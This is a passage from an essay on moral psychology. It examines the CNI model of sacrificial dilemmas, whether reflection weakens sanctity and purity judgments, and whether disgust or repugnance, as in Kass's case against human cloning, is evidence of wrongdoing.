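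They also doubt that researchers can reverse a dilemma without changing the norm. The norm against killing a patient for organs is much stronger than the norm requiring a surgeon to stop a colleague from doing so. Stopping a colleague may also provoke retaliation or weaken lines of authority, and the colleague may know something the surgeon doesn't. The same objection applies to Crone and Laham's bystander, who has to overrule the person at the switch.

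Finally, participants may disagree with the researchers about what the norms are. In one CNI dilemma, paying a ransom would save a journalist from being beheaded, and the researchers count paying as following the norm of saving a life. But someone might believe in a rule against paying kidnappers. When Baron and Goodwin asked people which option a rule favored in several dilemmas, many gave answers that conflicted with the CNI researchers' assumptions.

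Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, accept that a preference for inaction can be deontological, and that some of their descriptions had been misleading. But they argue that this preference is still a different pattern of behavior from following norms, because someone who follows norms will act when a norm requires it. They also agree that prohibitions are usually stronger than duties to help, but they don't consider this a flaw in the dilemmas, because N and I are measured separately to detect such differences. As for the participants who saw different rules, the researchers reply that the model describes how answers change between versions and is not a description of what people are thinking.

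A third person, Carla, illustrates the concession in this reply. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she ignores consequences. She follows prohibitions on killing 80 percent of the time and duties to rescue 40 percent of the time, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to act. She will refuse to give the drug with probability 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90, and fail to send the student home with probability 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. Under the model, her N would be 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and her I would be 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

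Carla therefore appears to have a general preference for inaction, when she only has a weak sense of duty to rescue. Her score describes her behavior accurately but could mislead readers about her motives, since someone who dislikes getting involved could have the same score. The model can show that two people who both refuse a sacrifice differ in other cases, as Ana and Ben do, but a high I score doesn't show why a person holds back.

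### Sanctity and the reluctance to act

Gawronski and Ng's table of 67 studies, from a search that ended in May 2023, lists no measure of moral foundations or disgust. These studies therefore can't show whether people with high purity scores refuse sacrifices because they follow norms, prefer inaction, or give less weight to the number of lives.

Earlier findings offer only hints. In Piazza and Landy's research, people with high sanctity scores were less willing to break rules for a better outcome, which suggests a high N. But following those rules often meant not doing something, such as lying or breaking a contract, so a reluctance to act could have produced similar answers. Aversion to playing God seems more like a high I, since people who think humans should leave certain decisions to a higher power might prefer not to intervene even to save a life.

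To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give people the Moral Foundations Questionnaire along with a full set of CNI dilemmas. When a norm requires saving someone, people with high purity scores should be especially willing to act if purity is associated with following norms, and especially unwilling if it is associated with a preference for inaction. The dilemma about the infected student would be a poor test, because people who worry about contamination might want to keep her in quarantine for that reason alone. The dilemmas about ransom or organ transplants would avoid this problem.

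Such a study would also need to be fairly large, because unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are. Suppose the true correlation between purity and the preference for inaction (I) is 0.30. If I is as unstable as the one-month study suggests, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.30 × √0.41, or 0.19, even if they measure purity perfectly. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that, they would need about 215 people, compared with about 85 if they measured I perfectly too.

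Researchers could use the same approach to study attitudes toward nature, where reverence and inaction don't always go together. In *Conservation lessons from taboos and trolley problems*, Schwartz (2021) cites a study of more than 88,000 projects that the US Fish and Wildlife Service evaluated for their effects on endangered species. The study found no case in which the agency stopped or significantly altered a project because it would jeopardize a species. Schwartz suggests that officials may regret harm they cause by acting more than harm they allow, although politics and economics may also explain the agency's record. If reluctance to act contributes, it leaves nature less protected.

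In most research on altering nature, participants judge actions that would change it, so people who revere nature and people who dislike intervening give the same answer. Asking about the bolts that climbers drilled into Cerro Torre could separate the two groups, because restoring the peak requires action. People who consider the mountain sacred should want the bolts removed, while those who simply prefer inaction should want them left in place.

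## Does thinking harder weaken sanctity judgments and refusals to sacrifice?

Saying that people who condemn harmless incest, or who refuse to push a man off a footbridge, haven't thought hard enough could mean that reflective people tend to have fewer sanctity concerns than others. It could also mean that a person who stops to reflect will change their verdict. The first claim can be true when the second is false, because reflective people may have fewer sanctity concerns for reasons other than their reflection.

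### Thinking style and purity scores

Psychologists often measure how reflective people are with self-report questionnaires. "Need for cognition" is how much someone enjoys effortful thought, and "need for closure" is how much they want definite answers and dislike ambiguity. In their last study, Hannikainen and colleagues gave 216 people questionnaires on both, along with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The table shows the correlations.

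| Foundation | Need for cognition | Need for closure |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Fairness | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Loyalty | −0.31 | 0.20 |
| Authority | −0.28 | 0.21 |
| Purity | −0.31 | 0.31 |

People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition, cared about harm and fairness as much as other people did but scored lower on all three binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity). Need for cognition and need for closure are weakly correlated (−0.22), and the published figures imply that together they account for about 16 percent of the variation in purity scores. That is a fairly strong result for a survey, but it isn't specific to purity, because need for cognition predicted loyalty just as well, and loyalty has little to do with disgust or the body.

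Enjoying thinking is different from being good at it. The Cognitive Reflection Test measures performance with short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one version, cheese and crackers cost $2.20 together, and the cheese costs $2.00 more than the crackers. The crackers cost 10 cents, but many people answer 20 cents.

Ward and King, in *Individual Differences in Reliance on Intuition Predict Harsher Moral Judgments*, gave three such puzzles to 312 people. Those who solved more of them scored lower on purity (a correlation of −0.32) and loyalty (−0.26). Better solvers were also more educated and slightly more liberal, but neither difference explains much of the link with purity. The published correlations imply that this link is still about −0.30 after controlling for either education or politics alone.

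Religion might explain more of the link, but this study didn't measure it. Reynolds et al. (2020), in *Bound Together for God and Country*, suggest that a less analytic style leads people to endorse the binding foundations, which support both religious belief and conservatism. Religion could also influence both thinking style and the binding foundations, since a religious upbringing may teach children that some things are sacred and that they shouldn't try to work out every moral question for themselves.

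### Who condemns strange acts?

Ratings of general principles may not match people's judgments of particular cases. Ward and King therefore asked people about strange acts that do no obvious harm, such as having sex in a grandparent's bed or cleaning with an old flag. They also measured "faith in intuition" with statements such as "I often go by my instincts when deciding on a course of action."

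In each of the first three studies, people with more faith in intuition condemned the strange acts more, with correlations of 0.38, 0.28 and 0.40. For plainly harmful acts, such as tax fraud or kicking a dog, the correlation was 0.22 in the first study and not statistically significant in the second. A general tendency to judge harshly therefore does not fully explain why intuitive people condemn the strange acts more, although the first study suggests it may play a small part.

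Purity scores explain some of this pattern. In the third study, the correlation between faith in intuition and condemnation fell from 0.40 to 0.25 after controlling for purity. People who did better on the puzzles also gave more lenient verdicts (−0.44), and controlling for purity weakens this link only to about −0.33, by my calculation from the published figures. Reflective people therefore seem to be more lenient about strange acts partly for reasons other than their lower purity scores.

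In a study published in 2014, 572 American adults judged whether three acts would still be wrong in a country where everyone had agreed they were OK: a brother and sister kissing passionately in secret, a man wearing pajamas to work, and someone selling fake concert tickets. People who solved more of the puzzles were less likely to say the kissing (a correlation of −0.17) or the pajamas (−0.14) would still be wrong there. The correlation for the fake tickets was almost exactly zero.

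The researchers concluded that reflective people are better at setting aside the rules they live by, and therefore at distinguishing harms that depend on local custom from those that don't. The pajamas result supports this, since hardly anyone has a deep conviction about office clothes. The sibling result is less persuasive. People who think incest violates something sacred should say that it would be wrong in any country, because a vote can't change what is sacred, and they may not be failing to imagine different rules. The correlation of −0.17 is also small, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation.

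Some of these participants had first looked at pictures of feces and vomit or swallowed something they found disgusting. This made no difference to their verdicts, whether or not they were good at the puzzles.

### Tests that grade moral reasoning

An older line of research grades people's moral reasoning. Kohlberg scored interviews about cases such as the Heinz dilemma, and James Rest turned the method into a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. People read a dilemma, rate a list of considerations, and rank the most important ones. Their main score is the share of their top rankings that go to "postconventional" considerations, such as basic rights or the principles a fair society would be based on. Considerations about upholding the law and keeping social order belong to a lower stage.

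Galen Baril and Jennifer Cole Wright compared this test with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2012. People whose answers were more postconventional tended to give less weight to the binding foundations.

The test's scoring makes this result likely in advance, so it is weak evidence that better moral reasoners outgrow sanctity. Kohlberg equated morality with justice, so the highest stage consists of reasons about justice and rights. Someone who argues carefully from the sacredness of the body, or from what God requires, gets no credit for arguing carefully. The test scores people on which reasons they prefer, and the purity scale measures a preference for reasons that the test ranks lower.

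Nicholas Emler and colleagues showed in 1983 that a low moral reasoning score doesn't always reflect a lack of ability. When they asked conservative students to answer as a left-wing radical would, the students' scores rose. The students evidently recognized the higher-scoring reasons but didn't usually choose them. A fairer test would grade how well people defend a conclusion, whichever moral foundation they start from.

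### Making people think more, or less

Ward and King tested experimentally whether reflection itself changes verdicts. In their third study, they asked some participants to consider whether each strange act had harmed anyone, had a victim or had broken a moral principle before judging it. These participants gave an average wrongness rating of 3.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.35 for those who judged the act first. In their fourth study, 233 people explained their reasons either before or after giving their verdicts. Those who explained first gave an average rating of 3.36, compared with 3.82 for the others (*d* = 0.27).

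Reflection therefore reduced condemnation by about half a point. Part of the effect may come from the questions, though, because asking whether anyone was harmed suggests that harm is what matters. Asking first whether the act defiled anything might have increased condemnation.

The experiments also suggest that failing to stop and think doesn't fully explain why people with more faith in intuition condemn strange acts more, since making everyone stop didn't weaken the link. Faith in intuition predicted condemnation about equally well whether people considered harm before or after judging, and deliberation in the fourth study didn't significantly change the link either. In a fifth study, faith in intuition still predicted condemnation when people had to categorize the acts quickly.

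That last result suggests that less intuitive people may feel less revulsion to begin with, since they had little time to talk themselves out of it. If so, their leniency comes from lasting differences in what they value or notice, and we shouldn't expect an intuitive person to agree with them after thinking about the case for a few more minutes.

Other studies have tried to make people think less. *The role of cognitive resources in determining our moral intuitions* (Wright and Baril, 2011) tested whether liberals score lower on the binding foundations because they make an effort to override intuitions that everyone has, or because conservatives make an effort to build those intuitions up. When tasks tired people's self-control or divided their attention, conservatives gave less weight to the binding foundations and so answered more like liberals. This favors the second explanation. If sanctity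 concerns were gut reactions that only thinking can restrain, we would expect the opposite result.

The thesis *Effects of ego depletion on moral judgement* contrasts this finding with a 2015 paper by Laura Van Berkel and colleagues, in which tired participants gave more weight to the foundations that conservatives favor. In 2021, Ozan Isler, Onurcan Yilmaz and Burak Doğruyol reported that intuitive thinking had no effect on people's foundation scores in tests with much larger samples. The original finding is therefore weak evidence that sanctity judgments take effort, and the evidence that distraction strengthens them is no better.

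The kind of thinking may matter more than the amount. According to PsyPost's *Abstract thinking increases focus on harm and fairness*, Jaime Napier and Jamie Luguri found that both liberals and conservatives valued the binding foundations less when thinking abstractly than when thinking concretely. A person who thinks hard about morality in general may end up with principles about harm, while one who thinks hard about a particular grave or shrine may become more convinced that it deserves protection.

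### Reflection in sacrificial dilemmas

Joshua Greene's dual-process model predicts that more reflection will make people more willing to sacrifice one person to save others in trolley cases. According to the model, an automatic emotional reaction makes people refuse the sacrifice, and deliberate reasoning about harms and benefits makes them accept it.

Gawronski and Ng combined the studies that had used the CNI model to test this. The studies measured or changed reflection in many ways, including time pressure, distraction, puzzles and instructions to think carefully.

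| Parameter | Average correlation with reflection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to consequences (C) | 0.082 | 0.020 to 0.143 |
| Sensitivity to norms (N) | 0.118 | 0.035 to 0.200 |
| Preference for inaction (I) | −0.001 | −0.080 to 0.078 |

Reflection was associated with slightly more sensitivity to consequences, as Greene's model predicts, but also to norms. Both effects were tiny, accounting for about 0.7 and 1.4 percent of the variation, respectively. Results varied between studies. For example, time pressure reduced sensitivity to consequences in a German study, while in two American studies distraction affected only the preference for inaction.

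The two small increases have opposite effects on refusals in an ordinary trolley dilemma. Under the model, the probability of refusing the sacrifice is (1 − C) × [N + (1 − N)I]. A person with a C of 0.25, an N of 0.60 and an I of 0.50 will refuse with probability 0.75 × 0.80, or 60 percent. If reflection raises C to 0.30 and N to 0.65, the probability becomes 0.70 × 0.825, or about 58 percent. The person refuses almost as often as before, even though reflection has made them more sensitive to both consequences and norms.

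### Thinking about reasons

Most of these studies varied how much people thought but not what they thought about. Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski tried to separate the two in three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Each participant judged 48 dilemmas. The researchers told some to think about reasons for their answers and others to rely on their intuitions. In the third experiment, they told another group to think about their intuitive reactions before answering.

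Kara-Yakoubian reports that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms in all three experiments. They became more likely to oppose actions that caused harm and to support actions that prevented it. Thinking about intuitions didn't have this effect, and differences in how long people took didn't explain the result. Thinking about reasons raised sensitivity to consequences only in the second experiment. It shifted people toward action in the first experiment, toward inaction in the second, and in neither direction in the third.

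These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only a gut reaction holds people back from the sacrifice, because asking for reasons should then have weakened the influence of norms. However, the researchers didn't control which reasons people considered, so people may have settled on "It would kill her" because it is easy to put into words.

Baron and Goodwin raise the broader concern that what the CNI model counts as a change in sensitivity to norms may really be a change in how people interpret ambiguous dilemmas. Someone searching for reasons might wonder whether the drug would really stop the virus, or whether the hospital director has the authority to give it. Their answers would then change because they were imagining different facts.

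### Better reasoners and the greater good

The best evidence for Greene's prediction comes from differences between people. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies. The first two compared answers to ordinary dilemmas with several measures of reasoning, with inconclusive results. In the third, a brain-scanning study of 50 people, those who accepted more sacrifices had a thicker cortex in part of the right prefrontal region, which is involved in planning and self-control.

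The other five studies used process dissociation to give people separate scores for improving outcomes and for rejecting harm. One study compared these scores with questionnaires, logic problems and the Cognitive Reflection Test. The other four used games that reveal whether people plan ahead. In one version, players choose spaceships that take them to planets with treasure. A player who relies on habit repeats whatever choice last paid off, while a planner works out which ship leads to the better planet.

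On average, people who were better at reasoning or more willing to do it scored higher on improving outcomes and no lower on rejecting harm. Unlike people with psychopathic traits, they seem to accept sacrifices because they care about saving the five lives, not because killing bothers them less.

Patil and colleagues found no link between reasoning and rejecting harm, while Ng and colleagues found that thinking about reasons increased sensitivity to norms. The methods may explain part of the difference. In the CNI model's terms, process dissociation's score for rejecting harm equals N + (1 − N)I, where N is following norms and I is avoiding action. If I is 0.50, a rise of 0.06 in N raises this score by only 0.03, so process dissociation could easily miss a small effect on norms.

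The two teams also studied different things. One looked at reasoning ability, which is a lasting trait, and the other at thinking about reasons, which anyone can do for a minute. Even reasoning ability may not have a single effect. Patil and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Nick Byrd and Paul Conway in which people who did well on arithmetic puzzles scored higher only on improving outcomes, while those who did well on logic problems scored higher on both improving outcomes and rejecting harm.

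### Are these judgments just gut reactions?

The case that sanctity judgments are gut reactions is stronger than the case that refusals to sacrifice are. People who trust their intuitions condemn strange acts more, and deliberation makes verdicts somewhat milder. The strong argument in defense of Julie and Mark also worked better on people who had time to think. But a half-point drop on a seven-point scale leaves most of the condemnation in place, and nobody has shown that reflection reliably lowers purity scores. In sacrificial dilemmas, thinking about reasons strengthened the influence of the norms that lead people to refuse. At most, Greene's model is right that reasoning also helps people take account of the five lives.

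Even a strong correlation with thinking style wouldn't show that a judgment is mistaken. Anyone can check that the crackers cost 10 cents, so we know that people who say 20 cents have made an error, but there is no similar way to check whether harmless incest is wrong. Treating success at the puzzles as a sign of being right about incest assumes that people who condemn it are making the same sort of mistake, which is the point in dispute.

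Gawronski and Ng describe research in which people with a high need for cognition, meaning people who enjoy thinking, were more sensitive to norms in dilemmas. If the low purity scores of people who enjoy thinking counted against sanctity, their sensitivity to norms would also have to count in favor of refusing to kill one person to save five. Many people who dismiss sanctity as unreflective also want to dismiss that refusal, but they can't use need for cognition to argue against both.

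Thinking style would be better evidence if researchers could identify the error that reflection corrects. If people condemned an incestuous couple because they had overlooked the contraception, and changed their minds after rereading the story, we could say that their first verdict rested on a false belief without assuming anything about whether incest is wrong. But a reflective person who knows the same facts as people who condemn the couple, and still disagrees with them, may just have different values.

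## Human cloning: is repugnance evidence that something is wrong?

Some defenders of repugnance think that people who recoil from an act have noticed something about it that others have missed, rather than merely having different values. The best-known defense of this view is about human cloning.

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe's cell. Polls showed overwhelming opposition to cloning people. Leon Kass, an American bioethicist who later chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, defended this reaction in a magazine essay that year and at greater length in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998).

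### What Kass thinks repugnance reveals

To clone a person, scientists would replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a cell from that person's body. The child would be the person's genetic twin, born years later. Kass says people are repelled by the idea of a woman giving birth to a copy of herself or of her dead father, parents replacing a dead child with a duplicate, and someone deciding who deserves to be copied.

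Kass concedes that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But in crucial cases, Kass calls repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it." To support this, Kass compares cloning with father-daughter incest, sex with animals and eating human flesh. Kass argues that nobody can fully justify our horror at these acts, but that this doesn't make us trust it less. Kass is suspicious of people who explain the wrongness of incest only by the risks of inbreeding.

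Haidt and Kass therefore interpret moral dumbfounding in opposite ways. Haidt thinks people struggle to explain their verdict because they reached it without reasons, while Kass thinks they have grasped something too deep to put into words. Kass concludes that widespread horror is evidence of a violation until someone rebuts it, and that the burden of argument falls on those who dismiss it.

Kass's list of horrors also includes rape and murder. A set of teaching notes, *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance (1997)*, objects that horror at these seems easy to explain. Murder takes someone's life, and rape is a terrible injury to someone who didn't consent. We trust our horror at murder partly because we have good reasons to condemn it, so the example does little to show that we should trust horror when we have no such reasons.

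Kass does give arguments against cloning. He says it would be a dangerous experiment on a child who can't consent, since the Scottish team had transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb. A cloned child would always face comparison with the original. Parents who chose a child's entire genetic makeup would be manufacturing the child and exercising a kind of despotism over it. If these arguments are good, opponents of cloning don't need to appeal to repugnance, so the appeal matters most to people who doubt the arguments but still feel revulsion.

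### Nussbaum and Kelly against disgust

In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that disgust is a bad guide to what the law should forbid. She thinks people feel disgust at reminders that they are animals who will decay and die. Because they can't escape their own bodies, they project sliminess, stench and decay onto other people, whom they then avoid. She uses this to explain antisemitism and the treatment of India's lowest castes.

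Nussbaum contrasts disgust with anger. An angry person can point to an injury, and others can check whether it happened and how serious it was. Someone who feels disgust may have nothing to point to except the feeling, and the feeling alone gives other people no reason to share it.

Daniel Kelly's *Yuck!* (2011) draws on the psychology of disgust to reach a similar conclusion, that disgust at something is no reason to think it wrong. On Kelly's account, disgust combines a defense against poisonous food with a defense against infection, and human groups later used it to enforce their norms and distinguish themselves from outsiders. Disgust errs on the side of caution because eating infected meat can be fatal, while refusing good meat only means missing a meal. Many people are therefore reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog feces, even when they know it is fudge. In moral life, the same caution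 leads people to treat others as contaminated on very little evidence.

The history of prejudice is good evidence that disgust can badly mislead people, but so can other emotions. Anger has driven lynch mobs, yet few people conclude that anger is never evidence of injustice. Nussbaum's warning may still apply to cloning in a way that Kass doesn't consider. If a society taught people that cloning was a pollution, as Kass calls it, they might come to feel disgust at cloned children too.

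### The debunking argument

Critics of repugnance can turn these points into an argument with four premises:

1. People condemn cloning because it disgusts them.
2. Disgust from an irrelevant source can make people condemn an act more harshly.
3. Disgust evolved to protect people from disease, so it doesn't respond to wrongdoing.
4. A feeling that doesn't respond to wrongdoing isn't evidence that an act is wrong.

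If all four are true, people's disgust at cloning gives them no reason to believe that cloning is wrong. The argument doesn't show that cloning is acceptable, since an act can be wrong even if people condemn it for a bad reason.

### Is the feeling disgust at all?

The words Kass hears most often about cloning are "offensive," "grotesque," "revolting," "repugnant" and "repulsive." People may use such words without feeling sick, as in the research on incest and modified food. In *What Disgust Does and Does Not Do for Moral Cognition*, Piazza, Landy and colleagues describe a study in which participants chose the facial expression that best fit offenses such as unfairness or bullying, and hardly anyone chose the face of a person about to vomit.

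If "repugnant" just means "morally appalling," the debunking argument's first premise fails, because germ avoidance doesn't explain moral disapproval. But Kass's argument also becomes circular, because it uses moral disapproval of cloning as evidence that cloning is wrong. Repugnance can be separate evidence only if it is something other than the belief that cloning is wrong.

Even when people feel disgust, it may not cause their moral judgment. Piazza and colleagues report a 2011 study in which a character could prevent serious harm by committing incest. Participants' beliefs about the overall harm to everyone predicted their judgments better than their disgust did. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for cloning, so it remains a plausible guess that disgust makes people condemn it.

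### A hypnotic word, a bad smell and a bitter drink

The second premise rests on experiments with incidental disgust, meaning disgust unrelated to the act people are judging. In a study published in 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized participants to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often." Participants then judged descriptions of moral offenses, half of which contained their word, and rated the same behavior as more immoral when the word was present. In a second experiment, some even found fault with a student council member who had simply chosen interesting topics for discussion.

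In 2008, Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues tried more ordinary ways of inducing disgust. In one experiment, participants who smelled a novelty "fart spray" judged offenses more harshly than those who smelled nothing. In others, participants worked at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting experience or watched a scene with a revolting toilet from the film *Trainspotting*. These three methods led to harsher judgments only among people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations.

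*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 such studies, including unpublished ones. The table gives the average increase in harshness as Cohen's *d*, where 0.2 is considered small.

| Studies included | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 |
| Published studies only | 0.17 |
| Unpublished studies only | 0.03 |
| Published studies, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 |

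The correction accounts for the possibility that small studies get published only if they find an effect. If no results are missing, chance should scatter the results of small studies evenly above and below the average. Here, too many of the small published studies had large effects. The trim-and-fill procedure estimated that ten studies with weak or negative results were missing, and adding them lowered the average to zero. This is only an estimate of what is missing, but the unpublished studies also suggest that the published average is too high.

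Even the uncorrected effect is tiny. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 14, a *d* of 0.11 is about 1.5 points. Landy and Goodwin consider this an upper bound, because participants might be annoyed with an experimenter who makes them smell or watch something vile, and so judge the people in the stories more harshly.

Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to affect moral judgments most. In a 2011 experiment with 57 people, Kendall Eskine and colleagues found that a bitter herbal drink made moral judgments much harsher than water did (*d* = 1.09). Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 samples from the United States and Europe (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*). The drink was disgusting, as intended, with a rating of 5.84 out of 7.

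Participants then rated six acts, such as shoplifting and eating one's dead dog, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after a sweet drink. Since ratings were slightly harsher after the sweet drink than after the bitter one, disgust can't easily explain the small difference between the bitter drink and water. The original study also found a stronger effect among conservatives. In the replication, conservatives were harsher after the sweet drink than after the bitter one, though only 142 of them were in that comparison.

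This replication didn't test Schnall's methods, but Piazza and colleagues cite another large study, published in 2016, in which disgust again had no effect on moral judgment. They also describe research by Cheng and colleagues in which fear, grief and excitement made judgments harsher by about as much as disgust did, and fast music also had an effect. If disgust has any influence, it may come from general arousal.

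The main evidence on the other side is *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, which found an average effect of 0.30 across 61 studies of temporary disgust. Its tests showed no clear sign of publication bias. But it included only peer-reviewed papers, and its list contains the original bitter-drink experiment but not the replication. It also counted outcomes such as political attitudes and willingness to volunteer. Average effects ranged from 0.41 for disgusting sights, tastes and other sensations to 0.05 for dirty surroundings and zero for cleaning tasks. I would put more weight on the large replications than on an average of such different studies.

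Correlations between disgust and moral judgment are more reliable. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found that easily disgusted people tend to make harsher moral judgments (a correlation of 0.23). But they also judge other things harshly, so this doesn't show that disgust causes their harsher moral judgments.

### What a weak effect means for both sides

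Haidt and other intuitionists used the experiments on incidental disgust to argue that emotion produces moral judgment, while debunkers such as Joshua Greene used them to argue that an irrelevant emotion distorts it. The philosopher Joshua May points out that both arguments need disgust to have a substantial effect on moral judgment. If disgust barely changes people's judgments, intuitionists lose some of their best evidence that feeling precedes judgment, and debunkers lose their evidence that an irrelevant feeling is responsible for people's moral beliefs.

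May also notes that the experiments mostly made people somewhat harsher about acts they already considered wrong. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* similarly distinguishes emotion that slightly changes an opinion from emotion that makes an act seem wrong to begin with. A debunker needs the second kind to explain why people condemn cloning at all, but there is little evidence that emotion has this effect apart from Wheatley and Haidt's student council story.

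However, these experiments tested disgust at smells, drinks and dirty desks, so disgust at cloning itself could still matter a great deal. Piazza and colleagues write that researchers cannot reliably show that a feeling caused by an act comes before the judgment of it. The null results may even support Kass a little, because they suggest that people usually don't mistake disgust at a room for disgust at an act.

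### Can disgust respond to wrongdoing?

Even if disgust evolved as a defense against disease, it need not respond only to disease now. Human vision evolved long before writing, but people use it to read. Disgust could similarly have acquired a moral use through culture, and two philosophers have tried to describe that use.

Alexandra Plakias argues that moral disgust protects people from social contagion. Bad conduct can spread through a group like an infection when people see others get away with it or come to think it normal. On this view, someone who recoils from a corrupt official is responding to a real danger. Victor Kumar argues that disgust is a fitting response to cheating, dishonesty and exploitation because these wrongs pollute relationships by destroying the trust they depend on. Disgust also makes people withdraw, which is a more sensible response to a cheat than attacking.

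These defenses rebut Kelly's claim that disgust never bears on wrongness, but they give Kass little support. Cloning a child isn't a form of cheating, and its spread could count as a moral contagion only if cloning were already wrong. Cloning might be exploitation if parents treated the child as a product, as Kass fears, but we can't learn whether they would from our disgust at the idea.

Repugnance is evidence that an act is wrong only to the extent that people feel it more often in response to wrong acts than to harmless ones. The New Atlantis' *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics*, which holds that deep wisdom lies behind our taboos, still describes instinctive moral responses as "not always reliable."

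Suppose people feel repugnance at 60 percent of the new technologies that are wrong and at 50 percent of those that are harmless. Someone who gave cloning a 50 percent chance of being wrong, and then learned that it repels people, should raise that estimate to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.50), or about 55 percent. If the rates were 90 and 10 percent, the estimate should rise to 90 percent. Repugnance would be evidence in both cases, but only in the second would it be strong enough to put a heavy burden of proof on defenders of cloning.

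Nobody knows how often repugnance has been right, and its record is mixed. Many white Americans once felt horror at interracial marriage. In vitro fertilization also disturbed many people at first and is now routine. Kass's answer to examples like in vitro fertilization is that people can get used to anything, including things they were right to find horrible, so the fading of a feeling doesn't show that it was mistaken. But then the later calm is no guide to what is right either, and we would have to judge in vitro fertilization by its effects on children and families rather than by repugnance.

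### Compassion evolved too

The debunking argument may also discredit too much. If we should distrust disgust as a moral guide because it evolved for another purpose, we should also distrust compassion, which probably evolved for the care of infants. Plakias similarly argues that the usual reasons for distrusting disgust would lead to skepticism about moral judgment in general.

Compassion can also mislead us. Caviola and Greene point out in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that a single identifiable victim can move people more than a hundred anonymous ones, and that people feel a stronger duty to a child drowning in front of them than to one dying far away. We still think suffering matters, and we correct our compassion by asking whether it matches how much people suffer.

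A debunker can reply that compassion responds to suffering, which nearly everyone agrees is bad, whereas disgust responds to slime, strangeness and foreign customs. This is a good reply, but it relies on a moral judgment about what matters, not on how either feeling evolved. A defender of sanctity will say that crossing certain natural boundaries matters too, and the evolutionary story can't disprove this.

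Nussbaum's point about reasons remains. Someone who objects to an act because it causes suffering can point to the suffering, and others usually accept that it matters. Defenders of sanctity have to persuade people who don't share their view that the boundary between cloning and ordinary reproduction matters. Kass tries to do this, which suggests that even he doesn't expect repugnance to be enough.

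### The same argument about trolley cases

In 2005, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer made a debunking argument about the footbridge dilemma. For most of human history, he argued, people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved a strong emotional reaction against this kind of violence but not against throwing a switch. Singer sees no moral difference between killing someone in a way that was possible a million years ago and killing them in a way that became possible only recently. He concludes that we should discount the reaction and rely on the reasoned judgment that five deaths are worse than one.

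Greene makes a similar argument with experimental evidence. Caviola and Greene describe a study in which 31 percent of participants approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, but 59 percent approved of dropping him through a trap door by throwing a switch. Both actions use his body to stop the trolley, but only pushing involves what they call personal force, and almost nobody thinks that should matter. If a friend phoned from the bridge for advice, we wouldn't ask whether the man was within pushing distance or standing on a trap door.

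This is better evidence than anyone has offered against repugnance at cloning, because it identifies a specific feature that changes people's verdicts and that they themselves would call irrelevant. But it discredits only part of the refusal, since 41 percent did not approve even with the trap door. Some of them may object to using a person as a means of stopping a trolley, which many philosophers consider morally relevant.

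Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, raise another problem. If people's verdicts change with an irrelevant feature, at least one verdict must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the experiment. People may be too sensitive to the victim when they have to push him, or not sensitive enough when they only have to throw a switch.

Greene therefore needs the broader argument that we should trust automatic feelings only about problems for which evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared us. Many moral problems today, including climate change and global poverty, are unfamiliar in this sense. If automatic emotion produces deontological judgments and conscious reasoning produces utilitarian ones, we should trust the utilitarian judgments about unfamiliar problems. Cloning would seem to be a clear example, since our ancestors never encountered it. Kass could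 reply that cloning is a question about parents, children and kinship, which people have a lot of experience with.

Dale and Gawronski use the CNI studies to argue against a link between deontological judgment and emotion. Greene's theory predicts that distraction will make people less sensitive to consequences, but it only made them more reluctant to act. The theory also predicts that asking people what they would do will make them more sensitive to norms, because the question involves them more personally, but it made them less sensitive. Greene could say that the reluctance to act is the emotional, deontological part. But in another study, a happy mood reduced people's sensitivity to norms and left their reluctance to act unchanged. Greene would have to link emotion with inaction to explain one result and with norms to explain the other.

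The reply is a good objection to Greene's general theory, but it doesn't address the finding about personal force, because none of these studies compared pushing someone with dropping them through a trap door.

Caviola and Greene also report that patients with damage to a brain region needed to bring emotion into decisions are more willing than others to push the man. This supports the idea that emotion makes people refuse. It doesn't show that people would judge better without the emotion, because these patients often behave badly in ordinary social life.

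Singer's argument also faces the parity objection. The belief that five deaths are worse than one may come from reasoning, but that reasoning starts from the conviction that each death is bad, which evolution also helped produce. Singer thinks reason can support this conviction independently, but a deontologist can say the same about the conviction that nobody may use another person to stop a trolley. Caviola and Greene accept that psychology can't prove utilitarianism right, and claim only that psychology can weaken some of the intuitions people hold against utilitarianism.

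### The reversal test

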